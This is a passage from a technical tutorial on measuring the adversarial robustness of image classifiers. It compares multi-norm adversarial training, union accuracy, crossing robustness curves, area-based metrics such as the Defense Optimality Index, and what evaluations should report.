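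Some papers report the average over the three norms instead. This is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks a norm at random before seeing how the model responds, and it can hide very low accuracy in one norm. In Scionis and colleagues' data, an l-infinity-trained model by Cui and colleagues scores 67.8% in l-infinity, 70.9% in l2 and 10.3% in l1, for an average of 49.7%. Jiang and colleagues' l1-trained model has almost the same average, 49.9%, but its lowest score is 35.5%.

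### Training for several norms

The obvious way to raise union accuracy is to train against attacks in several norms. Croce and Hein compared five such methods with single-norm training, using the same ResNet-18 architecture and the CIFAR-10 reference budgets.

| Attacks used in training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
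| l2 only | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| l1 only | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
| SAT: one of the three norms, chosen at random for each batch of images | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| AVG: all three, with their losses averaged | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| MAX: the strongest of the three for each image | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| MSD: one attack that takes the strongest of three steps each time | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
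| E-AT: l1 or l-infinity, one per batch | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 42.4% |

All five methods roughly double the best union accuracy of single-norm training, but their ranking depends on whether average or union accuracy is used. SAT ties for the best average but is 3.6 points behind MAX in union accuracy. MAX has lower l1 accuracy but does better in l-infinity, where all five methods are weakest.

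A network that is already robust in one norm can be trained further for robustness in others instead of being retrained from scratch. Croce and Hein took an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 and trained it with E-AT for three more epochs, or passes through the training images. E-AT attacks each batch in either l1 or l-infinity, and more often chooses the norm in which the network is currently making more mistakes.

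| | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| After three epochs | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The network gained 41 points of robust accuracy in l1 and lost 3.8 in l-infinity. The low initial l1 score therefore wasn't a limit of the architecture. Robust accuracy in l2 also rose by 8.3 points, although E-AT uses no l2 attacks. An epoch took 160 seconds, compared with 466 for MAX, which runs three attacks on every image. Starting from a network without adversarial training worked much less well, so the earlier l-infinity training also helped with the other norms.

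The same procedure worked on a much larger l-infinity-trained network, with extra training images. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest that Croce and Hein knew of in 2022, while l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

Recent results are hard to compare with that figure because they use other datasets, budgets or network sizes. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to avoid using the same parameters against every attack. They start with two networks of the same design, one l1-trained and one l-infinity-trained, and find a path of intermediate parameter settings between them. Each point on the path is a working network with its own strengths. They then build a model with four versions of each of three layers, taken from different points on the path. A small routing unit in each of these layers picks a version for each image.

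With l-infinity, l2 and l1 budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, this model reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100. With budgets of 4/255, 2.0 and 75, it reached 39.7% on ImageNet-100. Both figures are just over 2 percentage points above the better of two earlier methods. An attacker might try to steer an image to the version of the network least able to handle it, so Zhang and Wang exclude points on the path where the network is too weak in any one norm.

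*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's multiple-norm method with a penalty based on statistics of the network's parameters. It reports state-of-the-art union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but at two other sets of budgets, one with the l-infinity budget lowered to 2/255 and one with the l2 budget raised to 1.5.

Yan and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 reference budgets and trained on l-infinity and l1 attacks together. Their best union accuracy was 40.6%, from networks far smaller than Croce and Hein's largest. They also found that a model's l1 robustness can vanish late in training while its other scores barely change. The table compares two stages of training for a large convolutional network optimised with Muon.

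| Version | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best l-infinity accuracy during training | 76.4% | 40.0% | 61.2% | 47.7% | 39.2% |
| End of training | 86.5% | 37.9% | 61.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Without an l1 test, the final version looks better, since it gains 10 points of accuracy on clean images and loses only 2 under l-infinity attacks. Anyone training for several norms should therefore use union accuracy to choose which version to keep.

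### Whether robustness in different norms must trade off

Every multiple-norm model in Croce and Hein's table is less accurate in l-infinity than the l-infinity specialist and less accurate in l1 than the l1 specialist. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid such a trade-off on their artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones.

The reason becomes clear from comparing two attacked inputs. If each weak feature leans towards the label by η on average, an l-infinity budget of 2η is enough to reverse that lean, and an l1 budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature between +1 and −1:

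| True label | Attack | Strong feature, usually | Average of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l-infinity, on all the weak features | +1 | −η |
| −1 | l1, on the strong feature | +1 | −η |

The two kinds of input follow the same distribution, so a classifier cannot use them to distinguish the true labels. If it predicts +1 on 70% of them, it is correct on 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The same holds with the labels swapped. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, so the average error is 50%, and stronger attacks could only raise it.

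The result depends on both budgets being large enough. The earlier classifier, which adds up 3,072 weak features with η = 0.036, does well in both norms if the l-infinity budget is η/2 instead of 2η. It keeps about 84% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and more than 97% against l1 attacks with a budget of 2.

We can't predict from the theorem how large the trade-off is for real images. One way to measure it is to train a specialist with the same architecture for each norm. If the specialists are as good as possible, and the same images remain correctly classified under attack in every norm, a single model's union accuracy could match the lower specialist score. The last column shows how far each multiple-norm model falls below that score.

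| Network and source | l-infinity specialist | l1 specialist | Union accuracy of the multiple-norm model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 points |
| ResNet-18 with MAX, Croce and Hein, 2022 | 48.1% | 59.5% | 44.0% | 4.1 points |
| ResNet-18, Yan and colleagues, 2026 | 45.8% | 53.1% | 40.4% | 5.4 points |
| ViT-B, Yan and colleagues, 2026 | 31.0% | 45.3% | 29.6% | 1.4 points |
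| Largest network, fine-tuned, Croce and Hein, 2022 | 65.6% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 14.4 points |

Tramèr and Boneh's row uses their smaller budgets and leaves l2 out of the union, while the other rows use the reference budgets and include l2.

The trade-off persists in later work but is much milder than in the theorem. For the first three networks, the shortfall is 4 to 5 points, with no clear improvement between 2019 and 2026. It is smaller for the transformer, although that network has less robustness to lose. The large network's shortfall of 14.4 points suggests that increasing size doesn't remove the problem, but three epochs of fine-tuning may also have been too few.

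These shortfalls don't prove that a better model is impossible. Tramèr and Boneh's multiple-norm CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so at least some of the difficulty was in generalizing robustness to new images. More data or better training might reduce that difficulty. But no amount of training helps on the artificial data, because the two kinds of attacked input are indistinguishable.

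### Whether the l1 budget is simply too harsh

The reference budgets are only conventions, so the first ResNet-18's 5.3% in l1 might reflect the choice of budget more than the model. A smaller l1 budget would give this model a higher score.

A network of this size can be robust at an l1 budget of 12, since Croce and Hein's l1 specialist had higher robust accuracy at that budget than their l-infinity specialist had at 8/255.

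A harsh budget lowers every model's score, so it doesn't explain why models change rank between norms. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 12 were trained against l-infinity attacks and six against l1 attacks, l2 attacks or attacks in all three norms. At the l1 reference budget, all six score at least 26.2%, while none of the 12 scores above 16.5%. In l-infinity, the order reverses, with the six scoring at most 44.1% and 11 of the 12 scoring at least 51.0%. The exception is Stutz and colleagues' model, which scores zero in every norm when tested without its option to reject an image.

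The ranking of the l-infinity-trained models also changes with the norm. Addepalli and colleagues' model is one of the weakest in l-infinity, at 51.1%, but has the highest l1 score of the 12. Cui and colleagues' model scores 67.8% in l-infinity but only 10.3% in l1.

Two models' l1 curves could cross, in which case a smaller l1 budget would rank the models as the l-infinity norm does. This is unlikely to matter much for Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's two ResNet-18s. The l2-trained model's average l1 distance is about 2.6 times the other's, so its lead isn't limited to a budget of 12.

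The objection is more serious for absolute scores. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 2.7% robust accuracy for a small transformer by Debenedetti at an l1 budget of 255, while Scionis and colleagues measured 36.0% for a transformer by Debenedetti and colleagues at an l1 budget of 40. The models may differ in size, but the first budget is also more than six times the second. A reader can't tell from either score alone whether such a model is robust enough for a particular use.

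Union accuracy also depends on the budgets, because the norm with the most demanding budget tends to determine it. In Croce and Hein's multiple-norm training, that norm was l-infinity on CIFAR-10 and l1 on ImageNet, where they used an l1 budget of 255. Two union accuracies are therefore comparable only if all three budgets match.

### Matching the norm to the attacker

The best reason to prefer one norm is that it describes what a real attacker could do. An attacker who uploads an altered image file can change every value, but may have to keep each change too faint to notice, which is close to an l-infinity limit. Someone who adds pen marks to a ballot before it is scanned is limited more by how much ink in total would go unnoticed, and the l1 norm adds up changes in the same way. For an attacker with limited power who injects a signal into a camera cable, l2 is a natural choice because a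 signal's energy is proportional to its squared l2 norm.

An evaluator can make this more precise by working out how large the attacker's perturbations can get in each norm, with the same arithmetic that converts the reference budgets. Here are two attackers on a CIFAR-10 image:

| What the attacker can do | Greatest l-infinity size | Greatest l2 size | Greatest l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all 3,072 values by up to 4/255 | 4/255 | 0.87 | 48.2 |
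| Set any two pixels (six values) to any colour | 1 | 2.45 | 6 |

A model that is robust at any one of the sizes in a row is robust to that row's attacker. The most useful test includes the fewest perturbations the attacker couldn't make. For the first attacker, this is l-infinity at 4/255, which allows exactly the perturbations the attacker can make. An l1 budget of 48.2 would also allow 48 values to change completely, which this attacker can't do.

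For the second attacker, who changes two pixels, an l-infinity budget of 1 is useless because it allows any image to become any other. An l2 budget of 2.45 is already more than half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes. The l1 budget of 6 is half the reference budget and gives a meaningful test. That test is still pessimistic because the budget also allows small changes spread over many pixels, so a model that fails it might withstand the two-pixel attacker. An attack limited to two pixels would show whether it does.

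So the choice between the two ResNet-18s depends on the attacker. The l-infinity-trained model is better against faint changes to the whole image, and the l2-trained model is probably better against large changes to a few pixels. If the attacker could make either kind of change, union accuracy is the right measure, and the l2-trained model is likely to score higher because the l-infinity-trained model can't exceed 5.3%.

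### Attacks that none of the three norms cover

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left barely changes how it looks, but it can change nearly every pixel value, some by a large amount, so the perturbation can be far outside the l-infinity, l2 and l1 budgets. Tramèr and Boneh tested an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model that had 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack at a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy fell to 8.9% when the attacker could instead rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. A model trained on rotations and shifts had 82.5% accuracy against them, but 0.0% against l-infinity attacks.

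A model trained on both rotation and l-infinity attacks had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more effective one for each image. But a real attacker could also combine them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the l-infinity budget. Such combinations reduced accuracy to 56.0%.

Croce and Hein tested whether training on several norms helps against eight unfamiliar attacks, including adversarial fog and snow, small patches, coloured borders and changes to the data that JPEG compression stores. All the models in the table had the same architecture, and the last column counts only images the model classified correctly under all eight attacks.

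| Training | Patches | JPEG | Fog | Snow | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 21.6% | 5.1% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
| l2 | 25.0% | 14.0% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| l1 | 41.3% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 8.6% |
| E-AT (l1 and l-infinity) | 37.7% | 38.7% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 15.9% |

E-AT's accuracy across all eight attacks was 15.9%, nearly double the best single-norm result. Most of its advantage over l-infinity training was against JPEG changes and attacks on small areas or a few pixels, and it did slightly worse against fog and snow. The 15.9% is also far below the 42.4% union accuracy that a smaller network reached with E-AT in the three norms. According to *Auto-ART*, Dai and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and found that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

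## Ranking models whose curves cross

A single budget gives a clear ranking, but another budget can reverse it if the models' curves cross. Risse and colleagues showed this in 2020 with five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same design but different training. The table gives their robust accuracy under l-infinity PGD attacks.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
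| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial, with a boundary penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Boundary penalties in l-infinity and l1 | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four robustly trained ones at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, which a stronger attack could reverse, but its 19-point deficit to the robust-loss network is much less likely to be reversed. Linear interpolation between the tabulated points shows those two networks' curves crossing at about 2/255, well inside the range that papers of the time tested.

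### Why a few budgets can't settle the order

Risse and colleagues also proved that no finite list of budgets guarantees a reliable comparison in general. For any choice of budgets at which model A should lead and others at which model B should lead, some data set and pair of classifiers will produce exactly that pattern.

Their proof puts all the data on a line, with one class to the left of a gap and the other to the right. Model A has its boundary at the left edge of the gap, so only left-hand points are close to it. Model B has its boundary at the right edge. Both models classify every point correctly, but the left-hand points determine A's curve and the right-hand points determine B's, so the two curves can have almost any shapes. Here is a case with a gap of 10 units and five points on each side:

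| Model | Distances of the nearby points | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 1, 5, 5, 9, 9 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The lead changes at every step. Someone who tested only budgets 2 and 6 would conclude that A is always better.

For two particular models, it's possible to do better, because robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. If A's accuracy at a larger budget ε₂ is higher than B's at a smaller budget ε₁, then A leads everywhere in between:

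$$\rho_A(\varepsilon)\ge\rho_A(\varepsilon_2)>\rho_B(\varepsilon_1)\ge\rho_B(\varepsilon)\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon_1\le\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_2$$

In the 2020 table, the robust-loss network has 43% at 4/255 and the ordinary one has 40% at 1/255, so the robust-loss network leads from 1/255 to 4/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the robust-loss and adversarially trained networks don't meet the condition (27% against 32%), so their curves could cross twice more there without the table showing it.

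Crossings don't carry over between norms either. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in l2 but not in l-infinity. This can happen because each linear classifier has its own stretch factor between the two norms. A smaller case, with two images of two values each and no limits on the pixel values, shows the effect:

| Classifier | Weights | l-infinity distances | l2 distances |
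|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.25 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.80 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.28 and 0.71 |

A's robust accuracy is at least as high as B's at every l-infinity budget. In l2, B's distances are √2 times as large as in l-infinity, while A's are unchanged. At an l2 budget of 0.27, A is robust on one image and B on both, but at 0.75, A is still robust on one and B on neither.

### How often rankings change now

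Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 models from four RobustBench rankings, each still based on a single budget.

Scionis and colleagues tested how much robustness rankings depend on the perturbation budget by running AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

Ranks can make small differences look large. At l2 0.5, five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8%. The lowest would climb four places by gaining two points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. Crossings between models that are far apart at the reference budget matter more. Scionis and colleagues report only one l-infinity pair whose order reverses beyond the reference budget. On ImageNet, a model by Rodriguez-Munoz leads Chen and Lee's by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but falls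 behind at larger budgets.

### The area under the curve

One way to avoid choosing a budget is to rank models by the area under their curves, which equals the mean smallest adversarial distance, as the first section showed with stacked strips. In symbols:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^\infty\mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i$$

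Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) used the same identity for certified curves in *MACER*. They say two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius, so they also report the average certified radius. The table compares a CIFAR-10 model trained with their method to one trained by Salman and colleagues. Both use randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5.

| Model | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Average radius |
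|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 12% | 0.726 |
| Salman and colleagues | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 0.709 |

The averages differ by about 2%, but the first model is 16 points ahead at radius 0 and 11 points behind at radius 1.75. Two models with nearly equal areas under their curves can therefore be almost the same, or have large differences that cancel out.

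### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues turn the area into a score between 0 and 1, which they report as a percentage. For each test image, they take the largest of the distances measured across all the models in their pool. These distances give the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. They call this curve the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier:

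$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i\max_g d_i(g)}$$

Here ρ* is the frontier, g runs over the models in the pool and ε_max is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends past that point, so both areas are complete and the second form follows from the identity above.

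The divisor is the same for every model, so within one norm and dataset the index ranks models in the same order as their average distances. Adding a model to the pool can therefore change every score, but it can't reverse the order of the models already there. Suppose models A and B have distances of (2, 6, 10) and (5, 5, 5) on three images. The frontier is (5, 6, 10), so A's index is 18/21, or 86%, and B's is 15/21, or 71%. Adding a third model with distances (0, 14, 7) changes the frontier to (5, 14, 10) and lowers A's index to 62% and B's to 52%.

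An earlier index has a more serious problem, because a new reference model can reverse its ranking of two other models. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's accuracy at each attack strength by the best achievable accuracy at that strength, then averages the ratios. It estimates the best accuracy by adversarial training. Suppose model A scores 80% and 10% at two budgets, model B scores 60% and 20%, and the best known accuracies are 80% and 20%. B wins by 87.5% to 75%. If someone then trains a specialist that reaches 50% at the second budget, A wins by 60% to 57.5%.

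Two CIFAR-10 models compared in l2 show what the Defense Optimality Index adds to accuracy at a single budget. At the reference budget of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' model leads Maini and colleagues' by 71.1% to 58.9% under AutoAttack, but its index is slightly lower, at 59.5 against 60.4. Maini and colleagues' model therefore has an average distance about 1.5% larger, and makes up for its 12-point deficit at 0.5 by leading at larger budgets. The order was the same when Scionis and colleagues used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, but a difference this small is best treated as a tie. The indices show that Wang and colleagues' large lead is limited to part of the curve, but not that Maini and colleagues' model is the better choice.

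The indices also suggest more l-infinity crossings than the one reported. On ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues' model is more accurate than Chen and Lee's at 4/255 (46.0% against 45.2%), but Chen and Lee's has the higher index (74.1 against 65.9). If Chen and Lee's model never led beyond 4/255, all its extra area would have to come from smaller budgets, where it would need an average lead of more than 5 points and then lose all of it by 4/255. A crossing beyond 4/255 seems more likely.

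### What the area rewards

The area under a curve gives every budget the same weight, so images with very large distances can dominate it. In the first section's ten-image example, one image has a distance of 20 and accounts for 27% of the area. Doubling that distance would raise the average distance from 7.5 to 9.5 without changing accuracy at any budget below 20.

A useless classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" is an extreme case. It classifies 10% of the images correctly, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its curve stays at 10% at every budget and the area under it is infinite. Even if the area is measured only up to an l-infinity budget of 1, it is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times that of the ten-image model.

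Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, make this objection to certified radii. They compare two smoothed classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes and a noise level of 1. One always gives the same label. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their average certified radii depend on how many noisy copies the certification uses:

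| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. The problem also affects published research. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that introduced customised models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius without improving accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues then set a new record for the average radius on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding the hard images during training.

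Some of this is specific to randomized smoothing. Raising the winning label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.1 times the noise level. This adds about as much to the average as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76 times the noise level. But any average distance favours easy images to some extent, because a misclassified image contributes zero however wrong the model is, while an image that is already safe can keep adding to the total.

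The full area also includes budgets at which the true label may change, so a model can score higher by keeping a label that no longer fits the image. In an older comparison, Dong and colleagues found that a TRADES model was more accurate than a PGD-trained one at an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The larger budget is more than half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes, so the PGD-trained model's lead there is a weak reason to prefer it.

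Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, object that the area under the curve depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models with different clean accuracy. This is a good reason not to read the area as a measure of robustness alone. But someone choosing a model for use cares about clean mistakes, and correcting for them can create a different bias. Of the two ten-image models in the section on collapses, the clustered one has an average distance of 7.4 and the spread-out one 7.5. If we count only the images that each model classifies correctly before the attack, the averages are 9.25 and 8.3, so the clustered model moves ahead because it gets one more clean image wrong.

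### Medians and limited areas

The median distance is the perturbation size at which the curve crosses 50%. A few extreme distances can't inflate it, and the classifier that always answers "frog" gets a median of zero. But the median ignores the rest of the curve. Using BIM, an attack much like PGD, Dong and colleagues measured a median l-infinity distance of 0.018 for RSE, a defence that averages predictions over random noise, and 0.016 for a model trained with a certified method. But at 8/255, or 0.031, the certified model kept 34.3% accuracy and RSE only 23.5%. The median is also zero for every model that misclassifies more than half the clean images, so it can't distinguish between them.

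A better summary for most purposes is the area up to the largest budget that matters, E, divided by E:

$$\bar\rho(E)=\frac1E\int_0^E\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\min(d_i,E)}{E}$$

This is the expected accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to E. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses it for certified radii and combines it with clean accuracy in a geometric mean. The geometric mean gives clean accuracy extra weight, since the curve already includes it as the value at budget 0.

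The table compares the summaries for the two ten-image models and the constant classifier. Distances and areas are in units of 1/255, and the constant classifier's full area covers budgets only up to 1.

| Model | Median distance | Full area | Average accuracy up to 8/255 | Average accuracy up to 16/255 | Average accuracy up to 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out distances | 7.5 | 7.5 | 69% | 44% | 37.5% |
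| Clustered distances | 9 | 7.4 | 80% | 46% | 37% |
| Always "frog" | 0 | 25.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The limit removes the constant classifier's advantage, but the choice of E still affects the ranking. The clustered model leads clearly when E is 8/255, barely at 16/255 and not at all at 20/255. An evaluator should therefore choose E before seeing the curves.

When two models have nearly the same average accuracy over the full range, splitting the range can show where each one leads. For the two certified models above, linear interpolation between all the tabulated radii gives average accuracies from 0 to 1.0 of 53% for Zhai and colleagues' model and 44% for Salman and colleagues' model. From 1.0 to 1.75, the averages are 24% for Zhai and colleagues' model and 31% for Salman and colleagues' model.

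No average shows how abruptly a model fails. Dai and colleagues measure this with a stability constant, the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between a training attack and others of similar strength. If both ten-image models had a training budget of 8/255, raising the attack budget to 9/255 would lower the clustered model's accuracy by 60 points and the other's by 20. The constant is useful when nobody knows the attacker's exact budget.

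### Judging two models

1. Decide which norms and budgets matter for the application before attacking either model. If some budgets are more likely than others, write down their weights as well.
2. Attack both models on the same images with the same number of queries, and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Add attacks designed for each model's particular defence.
3. Apply the checks for failed attacks, then plot both curves in each relevant norm.
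4. If one model leads throughout the chosen range and the lead is larger than the sampling error, attack that model harder, because extra work on the other one can't shrink the lead.
5. If the curves cross, find the crossing budget and compare it with what the attacker can do. When the attacker's likely budgets are all on one side, choose the model that leads there.
6. If the likely budgets are on both sides, compare the average accuracies over the chosen range, using the weights from step 1. When these are close too, call it a tie and decide by clean accuracy, running cost or the size of the worst failure.

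If model A's certified accuracy at some budget is higher than model B's accuracy under attack on the same images, A is more robust on those images at that budget, and no future attack can reverse this ranking.

For the two CIFAR-10 models in the index example, the procedure clearly selects Wang and colleagues' model when the attacker can't exceed l2 0.5, because that model is 12 points ahead at that budget. If the attacker's budget could be much larger, the near-equal areas are no reason to prefer either model, and the evaluator would need to know where the curves cross.

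### What to report

Someone who wants to check or extend a comparison needs more than a plot. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the source code and the exact trained model that the authors tested. They mention an earlier review of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. They also warn against following any checklist mechanically, because a broken defence can satisfy every item. With that caution, a report on robust accuracy across budgets should contain:

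- the architecture, training data, training norm and training budget of each model, with the trained parameters and code
- what the attacker knows and may do, and why the chosen norms and budgets fit the application
- clean accuracy, together with that of an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture; Bunzel found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points across the four rankings, although about half of the matches used a similar architecture instead of the same one
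- a curve for each norm, extended until accuracy reaches zero, and a table of its values at the reference budget, the training budget and a point just above each
- every attack, with its software version, loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and queries per image
- the results of the checks for failed attacks, including any runs in which accuracy rose with the budget
- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error for each difference between models
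- the budget at which each pair of curves crosses, and the accuracies on both sides
- the upper limit and weighting behind any area, and the full list of models behind any index that depends on a pool
- a file with the smallest distance found for each image in each norm, from which readers can recompute the curves, medians, areas and union accuracy
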